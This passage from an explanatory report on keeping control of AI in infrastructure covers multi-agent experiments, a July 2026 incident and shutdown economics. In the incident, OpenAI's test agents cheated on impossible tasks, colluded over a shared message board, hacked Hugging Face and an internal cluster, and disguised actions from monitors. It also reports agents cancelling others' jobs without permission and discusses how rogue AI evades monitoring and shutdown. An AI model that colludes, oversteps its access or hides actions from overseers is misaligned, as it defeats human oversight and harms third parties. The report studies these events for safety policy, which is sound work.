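| Researchers share a computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers share testing machines before a deadline | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible plan | 92% | 81% |
| Patients need urgent appointments at a full clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |
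| Friends share an order or a booking | One person's special request honoured | About twice as often as separate agents | About half as often as the coordinator |

In the first setting, agents that could not communicate achieved only 7%. Larger teams also had more idle members. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a region that measured only total output might reward interference.

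More communication did not always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could read shared patient notes but not message one another succeeded 81% of the time, while those that could do both succeeded 70% of the time. In 80% of the cases where the agents missed a patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order nearly always received the special request, but read it in time in only 47% to 67% of runs.

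Which remedies worked depended on the setting. A team lead helped the researcher agents share their budget but did almost nothing for the group orders. The best simple remedy there was to block checkout until the agent had read its messages. When Paliskara and colleagues reran Opus 5's failed runs with this change, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% without it. Stricter booking instructions raised the clinic's success rate to 95%, above the coordinator's. These fixes are simple, but Paliskara and colleagues found them after seeing what had gone wrong, and installing them required control of the platform.

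None of the agents in these experiments was trying to escape control, and higher scores didn't mean that people had more control. The results show that dividing work among agents has drawbacks, which would tempt the people running a region to hand everything to one coordinator. The AI critics Drexler proposes could still work if they only had to object, since they wouldn't have to agree on a plan.

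Differences between agents can make cooperation easier. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete. Groups running on a model called Sol completed 6.0 jobs on average. They completed 7.25 when each agent was given a different number, but only 5.1 when all were given the same number. The different numbers probably helped the agents avoid all making the same choice. Drexler wants overseers to differ because that should disrupt collusion. This result suggests that small differences might instead help them coordinate, though the differences he has in mind, such as opposed objectives, are much larger.

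### The attack of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another and attacked another company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI gave its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

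OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days, to test their hacking skills on practice programs. From July 8, many of them left messages for one another through a software service they shared. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, where they gained access to servers and some private data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

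The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to pass the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way. They soon worked out how to get the right answers by cheating, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check their methods. Wijk and colleagues find that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for solutions, but agrees that many kept going because of the scorer. The scorer did not check their methods, so they gained nothing from the attack.

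The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. Of the 533 agents on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined in, although their written reasoning showed they recognised it as out of bounds. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on a real company's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any agent alerting a person.

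Drexler's list of conditions that help or hinder collusion fits the episode fairly well:

| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | Few | Many | About 1,200 |
| Effect of a refusal | The scheme works without everyone | The scheme needs everyone | Refusals did not stop the attack |
| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims | Mostly one model, taking the same test |
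| Decisions | Repeated and visible to all | Made once and mostly hidden | Days of messages on a shared board |

The number of participants was the only condition that favoured Drexler's argument, and it did not prevent collusion. The attack is therefore weak evidence against a system built to Drexler's specification, but strong evidence that people can't assume they have such a system just because they meant to build one. It also undermines the earlier calculation with fifty critics, which assumed that critics decide independently, because these agents persuaded one another. In addition, a refusal to collude helps the overseers only if they hear about it.

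### How people noticed and regained control

People had several chances to notice sooner. The first known message between agents dates from May 12. Later that month, an internal team saw such messages, as well as forbidden internet access. On July 4 the agents' activity caused an outage, and security staff accidentally erased the message board while repairing the service. Those leading the response did not understand the board's significance. OpenAI resumed testing, and the agents rebuilt the board within about a day.

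Most of the attack on Hugging Face then ended for reasons that had little to do with oversight. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down, but they don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. Some agents turned to OpenAI's own systems and gained full administrative control of a research cluster. On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI connected this activity with the attack on Hugging Face the next day, about a week after the breach.

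OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company also found that the instructions and software used in ordinary ChatGPT could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. Both findings support the optimists' view that ordinary safeguards can help a great deal if they are used.

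OpenAI has since required this monitoring for tests of its more capable models. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible rule for tests, because stopping one does little harm. Pausing a grid AI during a January storm could do more damage than the suspected misbehaviour, unless operators had a working manual fallback.

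The investigation itself relied on an untrusted overseer. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and far too many records to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and often adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have. Agents had also disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and they might have missed more careful disguises.

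### Training that OpenAI paused

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it meant to release. In late August it was still postponing its largest planned run until smaller runs and tests gave more evidence that its models were aligned. The company says this work was costly and delayed its research.

OpenAI exercised real control by delaying the unfinished models, but it did so when this was easiest, before any customer depended on them. The decision would have been much harder if the same doubts had arisen after a port had dismissed its schedulers and come to rely on a model. Checks before release also do nothing to restrain a model inside the company, where the research model behind most of July's attack was running.

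### From present agents to a superintelligence

The July attack showed that AI agents can coordinate against their developers' restrictions without being told to. Greater intelligence is unlikely to remove that ability, so overseers of a superintelligence should plan for it. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an investigator's personal account, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one we get.

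The reassuring findings are harder to extend to a superintelligence. The agents got in one another's way, caused an outage and wrote down their plans in language that monitoring software could read. In the examples Wijk and colleagues found of agents discussing falsifying records, the target was the automated scorer, not people. A superintelligence that wanted to deceive its overseers might make none of these mistakes. However, the agents' willingness to cheat may exaggerate the danger, since OpenAI had given many of them impossible tasks and reduced their safeguards.

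The experiments also don't show a trend that could be projected to a superintelligence. In Srinivasan and colleagues' study, the most capable model had the largest gap between team and single agent on one task and the smallest on another, so the gap could be projected to grow or shrink depending on the task.

Carlsmith thinks that restricting what AIs can do is most promising for systems that are not yet superintelligent, which could then help people prepare for stronger ones. By the time anyone builds a full superintelligence, people would probably also need a mature science of giving AIs safe motives. The coastal region could first test its present agents by planting a dangerous switching plan and checking whether critics from different companies report it to the control room. If the critics stayed silent, the region would have a good reason not to connect them. A report would be weaker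 evidence about their successors, because a superintelligent critic might recognise the plan as a test.

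## Taking infrastructure back from an AI: exercises, plans and legal duties

If a critic reported a dangerous switching plan, someone in the control room would have to decide whether to turn off the grid AI. That person could have full authority and a working off switch and still leave the AI running, because the region would suffer too much without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls this a problem of dependence and argues that what matters is whether people can reverse a delegation in practice.

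### What it costs to use the switch

Let *p* be the probability that the AI will cause a disaster if it stays on, *D* the cost of that disaster, and *S* the cost of shutting the AI down. If a shutdown would reliably prevent the disaster, it is worthwhile when

p × D > S, or p > S/D

Suppose the disaster would do 1,000 units of harm. In the first year, the coastal region's engineers still know how to run the grid and the port themselves, so a shutdown would do 20 units of harm through delays and overtime. Shutting down is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 20/1,000, or 2%. Ten years later, the switch still works and the AI may be no more dangerous than before, but the schedulers have retired, other services have come to rely on the AI, and a shutdown would do 300 units of harm. By the same rule, the region should now leave the AI running unless the chance of disaster is above 30%.

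These figures are invented, but they show why dependence also makes greater demands on monitoring. Suppose that the chance of a disaster is normally one in 1,000, and that monitoring software catches 90% of real dangers but also raises a false alarm in 1% of safe situations. After an alarm, the chance of disaster is

0.001 × 0.9 / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8%

In the first year, that alarm would be reason enough to shut the AI down. By the tenth year, it would justify a shutdown only if the software's false alarm rate had fallen to about 0.2%. The region would therefore need much better oversight just as the AI was probably becoming harder to oversee.

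A 2025 RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on which warning signs matter most.

A manual fallback reduces the cost of a shutdown. Say that running the tenth-year region by hand would cost 30 units if the fallback worked and 300 if it didn't. The threshold then depends on how likely the fallback is to work:

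| State of the region | Expected cost of a shutdown | Chance of disaster that justifies it | Shut down after the alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20 | 2% | Yes |
| Tenth year, no fallback | 300 | 30% | No |
| Tenth year, untested fallback that works half the time | 165 | 16.5% | No |
| Tenth year, tested fallback that works nine times in ten | 57 | 5.7% | Yes |

The last two rows differ because testing finds missing keys and flat batteries while there is still time to replace them. A good fallback might also reduce the damage from a disaster by helping people recover. If it halved the damage to 500 units, the last threshold would rise to 11.4%, and the region could reasonably choose not to act on the alarm because it would have less to lose.

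The calculation assumes that whoever can shut the AI down weighs losses to the whole region. A port company might bear all 300 units of loss from a shutdown but only 250 of the 1,000 from a disaster, while its neighbours bear the rest. The company would then lose more by shutting the AI down than by letting the disaster happen, even if it were certain that the disaster was coming. This seems a stronger reason for legal duties than any doubt about the company's competence.

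A shutdown might also fail to prevent the disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that other copies may keep running, and that people and machines may already have acted on the AI's outputs. If a shutdown prevented the disaster only half the time, the tenth-year threshold would double to 60%.

Pessimists would object that the calculation should include human extinction, and that the loss would be far more than 1,000 units. If it were a million units, even the expensive shutdown would be worthwhile above a 0.03% chance of disaster. The normal chance in this example is already 0.1%. Anyone who accepts both that loss and that chance should conclude that the region should never have connected the AI, and that the quality of its alarms hardly matters.

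### How the cost rises without anyone choosing it

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five colleagues describe how a whole society could come to depend on AI. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A state that relies on its citizens' work and taxes has to take some account of what they want. As AI takes over the work, that pressure weakens, even if every AI does what its owner asks and none seeks power.

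Under competition, operators hand decisions to AI a little at a time. At first the AI at the region's port only suggests berths, and the harbour master approves them. Then a rival port drops its approvals and turns ships around an hour faster, so the region's port drops them too. Three years later it closes the training course for schedulers, because nobody has used the skills since. Each decision looks sensible to whoever makes it. Kulveit and colleagues add that a loss of influence in one part of society can cause losses in others, as when companies that profit from automation pay for lobbying against the rules that limit it.

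Some critics reply that people with trustworthy AIs would have excellent advisers. An owner could ask whether a decision would leave the region unable to manage on its own, and act on the answer. This would help with dangers nobody had noticed. It would help the harbour master less, since he or she already knows the danger, and an honest adviser would have to confirm that the port was losing customers because of approvals. The ports would need a common rule, which the AIs could at most help negotiate.

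*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that dependence could gradually reduce people's influence, but argues that delegation alone doesn't show that the loss is permanent. People may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace a system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The paper reasonably asks anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment to explain why all of these would fail. But losing control of infrastructure could be very serious without being permanent. A region that needed five years to retrain its port schedulers could in principle take back the port, but not during an emergency.

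Jackson (2026), a researcher at RAND, questions in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* whether competition has to reward the fastest adopter. Jackson expects damaging AI incidents to become normal, following the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable in complicated, tightly connected systems. In that case, the benefit left after subtracting the damage from incidents matters more than the speed of adoption.

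Suppose two ports can each gain 100 units a year from AI. The first connects it immediately and loses 40 units a year to incidents. The second spends two years preparing before connecting it, and then loses only 10 units a year. After six years, both ports have a net gain of 360 units, and from then on the second port is ahead.

Safeguards are therefore not always a handicap, but that is of little help to a cautious port if its customers leave in the second year and never come back. The cautious port also benefits only if incidents are frequent enough to hurt its rival. If catastrophes are very rare, neither port has a financial reason to prepare, because the port without a fallback would do better in most decades.

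### A rehearsal with rogue agents

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that rehearsed what a government might do once an AI is already out of control. RAND ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, players acted as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The scenario was set within the next 12 to 18 months, and players were to assume that technology and politics had changed little.

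In the opening turn, a huge cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power supplies. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks come in from around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible, but the players must recommend a response. Their options include military action and shutting down digital systems.

The second turn is set a week later. Investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

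Much of the discussion in the opening turn was about who had attacked. Players favoured very different responses depending on the answer:

| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
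| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its urgent help in the same week. If the attacker was an AI, a military response to China would waste time and alienate a government whose help was essential, and it might start a war. Uncertainty about the attacker is a separate problem from dependence, because it could stop people from acting well even if they could shut down every system without causing harm.

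Players settled on measures that would make sense whoever was responsible for the attack: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. They were more willing to take drastic action when they didn't know whether another attack was coming.

Players in all four sessions doubted that the government could carry out a large-scale shutdown of the affected systems, and wanted to switch off only the riskiest equipment. But they didn't know which equipment that was or what the wider effects would be. To decide what to protect, they fell back on the government's standard categories of critical infrastructure. Private companies own most of the machines they had in mind, and some of the manufacturers are abroad. Some players wanted physical switches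 built into such devices, since software on a compromised machine might not respond to a command to stop. In two sessions, players worried about the security of those switches and about civil rights.

By the second turn, players in every session assumed the damage to infrastructure might be too severe to repair easily. They wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care, and a private channel to the Chinese government that would be opened before any crisis. In one session they pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone networks they would need to organise this. They disagreed about the public's role. Some thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, and others feared the public would smash equipment needed for the recovery.

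Many players concluded that an effective response to the AI might be nearly impossible, but this evidence is weakened by the scenario, which the researchers had written so that the AI had already spread everywhere. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, 11 of them in a single session, and the rest were analysts. The exercise is better evidence of what a government would lack, because groups with very different backgrounds asked for much the same things. Hardly any of their requests depended on the AI being superintelligent.

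The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face suggests that the emphasis on attribution was right. OpenAI needed about a week to connect the breach with its own agents, which is as long as the gap between the exercise's two turns. Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the scenario with better tools for tracing an attack, which would show whether quick attribution leads to better decisions.

### Three ways to stop an AI everywhere

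Some players suggested using electromagnetic pulse weapons against the AI. A few months later, Michael Vermeer, one of the exercise's designers, examined that option and two others in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). The paper assumes the worst case, in which an AI has spread around the world, can survive without human maintenance, and threatens people on a huge scale. The United States might be able to carry out each of the three options alone and at short notice.

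The pulse would come from nuclear warheads exploding high above the ground. The electric field would reach 50,000 volts per metre near its peak, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and destroy small electronic parts. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field tenfold, and data centres are among the better protected buildings. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land (roughly 15 million square kilometres) would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

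Vermeer lists four conditions that would all have to be met for this to work. The pulse would have to damage enough equipment, and the United States would need enough suitable weapons. The attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. Other nuclear powers would have to not retaliate against what looked exactly like a first strike. The third condition looks especially doubtful for infrastructure, because power lines are more exposed to the pulse than computers in shielded buildings. People might black out their own cities and leave the AI running on backup power.

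Shutting down the internet would be less violent, and Vermeer considers three methods:

- The domain name system translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If all the servers went down, stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day. A capable AI could keep its own list of numerical addresses and might barely notice.
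- Large networks constantly announce which addresses they can reach. If all the biggest ones withdrew their announcements together, most of the internet would become unreachable. Many are outside the United States, however, and an AI might arrange new routes through smaller networks.
- Crews could disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the cables under the sea. There are more than a thousand such buildings and over 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

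None of these methods would remove the AI from the machines it already occupied. People would have to find and remove it without the internet while power companies, banks and emergency services were struggling with the same outage, so the dependence argument would apply on a global scale.

The remaining option is to release other software against the AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", simple programs that would copy themselves and use up the computing power the AI needs, and hunter programs that would find and delete it. Both ideas are speculative, and people might lose control of the new programs too. A hunter program capable of finding and deleting a superintelligence would presumably raise many of the same worries as the superintelligence itself.

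Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. Governments should therefore coordinate and plan before a crisis, and above all prevent one. This conclusion is convincing, but it doesn't mean that people could never stop a rogue AI, because Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as dividing networks or cutting the power to a data centre. The coastal region's grid AI runs on computers at known addresses, so cutting their power might stop it if it hadn't copied itself elsewhere. The region would then need another way to run the grid.

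### What AI does in infrastructure today

Most current uses of AI appear much easier to withdraw than the imagined region's. The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, give an official overview in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, a guide written with partners in five other countries. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, such as pumps and circuit breakers.

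According to the guide, operators typically use predictive models close to the equipment and large language models in the business offices. Some controllers run small pre-trained models that balance loads, spot anomalies or help keep equipment in a safe state. In control rooms, AI may look for early signs of a fault and alert operators. Across a site, it may predict which machines will need maintenance or recommend what to do next. Equipment makers are also building AI into their products, including models that predict grid frequency.

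The guide lists both established and potential uses of AI, so it doesn't show how common any of them are. But in nearly all of them, the AI either advises people or does a narrow task inside one device. If a maintenance model fails, engineers can go back to inspecting the generator on a schedule. Most operators who use AI this way are probably closer to the 20-unit shutdown than to the 300-unit one, so requiring a fallback now would be relatively easy.

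AI agents could change that. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI, in which almost a quarter were using agents at least moderately, but only one in five had a mature way of governing them. The survey covered companies in general, so it is weak evidence about power stations, though many of those companies may supply or serve infrastructure.

### Advice from nine agencies

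The most detailed official advice on keeping people able to take over from an AI is a guide that the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, joined in releasing on December 3, 2025 (NSA, 2025). In it, CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to provide failsafes that return any AI-run process to ordinary automation or manual control, and to set thresholds for when this should happen. Emergency plans should cover how to bypass or replace the AI, and supplier contracts should state when the operator can disable AI features.

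The agencies share Bainbridge's worry about fading manual skills. They suggest training people to check the AI against other evidence, such as separate temperature and vibration sensors or their own senses. They want operators to limit the AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They also say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment.

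A utility that followed all of this would be well placed to switch off its AI. But the guide is voluntary, and it was written for fairly modest systems. Its worked example is a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, where a mistake might mean replacing a part too early. Keeping a person involved in every significant decision is realistic for that model but would be very hard for an AI that adjusts a whole grid every second.

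### A stop button under European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act legally requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supplies. It is less clear whether the category would cover a port's scheduling system.

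These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, including those used in critical infrastructure. The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), reports that amendments in force since July moved that date to December 2, 2027. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives August 2, 2028, for high-risk AI built into other products.

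*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds no clear duty on users of an AI system to put into practice the oversight measures its supplier specifies. The supplier must build in the means of oversight or specify measures for the user to take. The user must follow the instructions, assign competent people, monitor the system, and suspend it if certain risks arise. A utility might still buy a grid AI with a well-designed stop button and never practise using it.

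They also doubt that Article 14 suits AI agents. Someone must specify the triggers for an automatic emergency stop in advance, which is difficult when the system keeps meeting new situations. Undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and some actions are irreversible. Oversight under the article also depends on people being able to follow what the system is doing in real time.

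The phrase "safe state" is also a problem for infrastructure. A factory robot is usually safe once it stops moving, but a power grid may black out if its controller simply stops, and a blackout is not a safe state for a hospital. The stop button would have to transfer control of the grid, for example to a simpler controller or a trained crew. If lawmakers or the courts read "safe state" this way, Article 14 might indirectly lead suppliers to provide a fallback, but it would still not oblige the utility to keep a crew practised in running the grid.

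Companies have begun to write their own rules. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct would require the company's models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code covers how a model behaves when someone shuts it down, but it cannot prepare a port to operate without the AI. The 300-unit shutdown would therefore be just as expensive even if the AI obeyed perfectly.

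### The clause that Montana removed

Montana came closest to requiring a tested fallback. State senator Daniel Zolnikov's bill, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), was mainly meant to protect people's right to own and use computers from government restrictions. As introduced, it also placed three duties on anyone who used AI to control critical infrastructure:

- They had to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time".
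- Before a full shutdown, they had to consider the disruption it might cause.
- They had to review a risk management policy every year and test it. The policy had to include a fallback mechanism and a plan for continuing to run the facility without the AI.

The last duty is very close to what is needed if the dependence argument is right. It would have made operators check regularly whether they could still manage without the AI, and so limited the harm from a shutdown. The wording was loose, since "reasonable" might mean ten minutes for a grid and a week for a port, but regulators could have worked out the details for each service.

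The Montana Legislature removed all three duties before it passed the bill, and replaced "requiring shutdown capabilities" in the title with "requiring a risk management policy". The remaining duty, now in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), is for the operator to develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised national or international framework. The operator can do this after it has started using the AI, and a plan written to meet federal requirements is enough.

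The final act is also narrower. It applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a phrase it doesn't define. It excludes cybersecurity and networking software, and AI that performs a narrow procedural task. An operator might argue that a program that only opens and closes valves performs such a task, even if the valves carry a whole town's water.

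Some operators will no doubt write a risk management policy that includes a tested fallback, but an operator could also comply with a document that nobody had ever tried out. FirstEnergy's experience in 2003 and Spain's black-start problems in 2025 show that arrangements that look adequate on paper can go badly wrong.

### Whether anyone has to test a fallback

None of the rules described here requires the operator of AI-run infrastructure to prove regularly that it can do without the AI:

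| Rule | Binding? | Ability to stop the AI | Tested ability to run the service without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, December 2025 | No | Recommended | Recommends failsafes and keeping up manual skills |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for most of these systems from December 2027 | Required of the supplier | Not required |
| Montana's bill as introduced | Never became law | Required | Required, with an annual review |
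| Montana's act as passed | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Microsoft's draft code | Only within Microsoft, once adopted | Models must accept shutdown | Outside its scope |

Grid operators and banks must also follow general rules on reliability and continuity, some of which may require drills for restoring a service. These drills would help against an AI failure only if people did them with the AI switched off, since a utility could otherwise pass by letting its AI plan the restoration.

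A proper test could start small, with the coastal region running one-twentieth of its grid and port by hand on a mild Sunday. If the fallback failed completely, the region would lose about 15 units, assuming damage is proportional to the area affected, compared with 300 if it discovered the same fault in an emergency. The test would also give the crews practice and show the operators which services had come to depend on the AI.

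A small test could miss faults that appear only when the whole region switches at once, because neighbouring districts would still have their AI and could lend power and staff. The region would have to work up to larger tests, which cost more and annoy customers, and each company would prefer to let another go first. After several years without an incident, a manager looking for savings would probably cut the drills first.

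## What experts expect

A region has to decide how much to spend on drills and fallbacks before anyone knows how likely its AI is to get out of control. Several research groups have asked experts for estimates, which vary widely, partly because the experts disagree and partly because the groups asked different people different questions.

### National security practitioners in 2026

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American practitioners between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. The respondents' median forecast was that AI would match human knowledge and intelligence in every domain by 2032 and significantly surpass it by 2038, though twenty respondents thought AI would never significantly surpass it.

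The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75% and clustered towards those two ends, so the median poorly describes what most respondents believed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, which announced the results, misreported the median as the share of respondents who expected AI to escape control.

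The same people were much less worried about mass death. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of human extinction below 1%. Many may have been picturing a slow loss of control. Some 39% ranked people gradually ceding agency to AI among their top three threats, and one worried that AI might silently eliminate backups and that human skills would fade.

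*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts both people passively ceding control to AI and AI actively undermining their control as loss of control. A single probability for both is of limited use to a port or a utility, because schedulers forgetting how to do their jobs and an AI hiding data from its operators call for different precautions.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues put a more practical question to 42 respondents, mostly cybersecurity experts, asking how confident they were that operators could regain control of an AI that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. None was highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, and 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible. The largest group, 48%, said it "depends entirely on implementation". That answer fits July's attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI could have caught early by using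 its monitoring software. The survey closed six days before OpenAI announced the incident, so the company's account of it couldn't have influenced the answers.

### Other recent panels

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and its 272 participants each estimated the chance that the risks in their own field would lead to catastrophe by late 2030. For misaligned AI, the average was about 17% if companies and governments took no further precautions, and 9% if they took practical, cost-effective ones.

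These figures are higher than the extinction estimates partly because the bar for catastrophe was lower. Either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion would count. A long enough blackout could meet the financial threshold even if people regained control of the grid afterwards. Forecasting tournaments with much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

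Anderson and Rainie (2026), in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, heard from 386 technology experts between December 2025 and February 2026. Some 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key social systems within ten years. 56% said that once AI was that advanced, it would influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions. Because this answer covers influence as well as control, experts could have agreed with it whether or not they expected humans to stay in control. A navigation app, for example, influences drivers who are free to ignore it.

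An earlier canvass, which the same centre at Elon University published with the Pew Research Center in 2023, dealt more directly with control. Of 540 experts, 56% expected that by 2035 designers would not give people easy control over most technology-aided decisions in their lives, while 44% expected that they would. The experts were predicting what companies would choose to build, so those in the majority could still have thought that controllable systems were possible.

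Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, ran a Delphi study for RAND with 24 American experts in January and February 2025. They asked about 11 kinds of legal and policy measure that might give developers a reason to prevent catastrophes. The experts doubted that most of the measures were desirable or feasible, and their doubts about feasibility grew over three rounds. They were most hopeful about voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks, and they rated mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards among the least promising measures.

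If that panel was right, the federal government is unlikely to require anything like Montana's abandoned fallback test within the next five to ten years. But the panel met well before the attack on Hugging Face, and its 24 members are too few to represent American expert opinion. In 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues questioned 42 experts, most of them in cybersecurity, and 93% favoured some kind of regulatory standard for AI cyber risks. This is compatible with the panel's forecast, because people can want a rule and still doubt that they will get it.

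### How the wording changes the answer

The best evidence about wording comes from an older and much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In the autumn of 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers. It asked some of them about AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and asked others about the same outcome arising from people's inability to control AI.

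| Cause named in the question | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Answers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |

The researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% when the question asked about AI advances in general, and 10% when it specified a failure to control AI. Failing to control AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and a smaller survey a year earlier found the same gap. Perhaps a definite cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. Anyone who quotes 10% as the researchers' estimate of losing control should also mention the 5%.

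Critics have also asked whether the survey's approach encouraged gloomy answers, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Researchers can seem almost unconcerned when asked a different kind of question. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, compared with 11% for malicious use. But these figures rank worries, and a researcher who saw a 10% chance of extinction might still worry more about fraud that is already happening.

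One AI Impacts question, probably easier to answer than those about extinction, asked whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only 20% of 912 researchers gave this better than even odds. Operators who don't know why a grid AI proposes opening a line can still refuse, but they will find it harder to tell when they should.

### Who answers, and how good their guesses are

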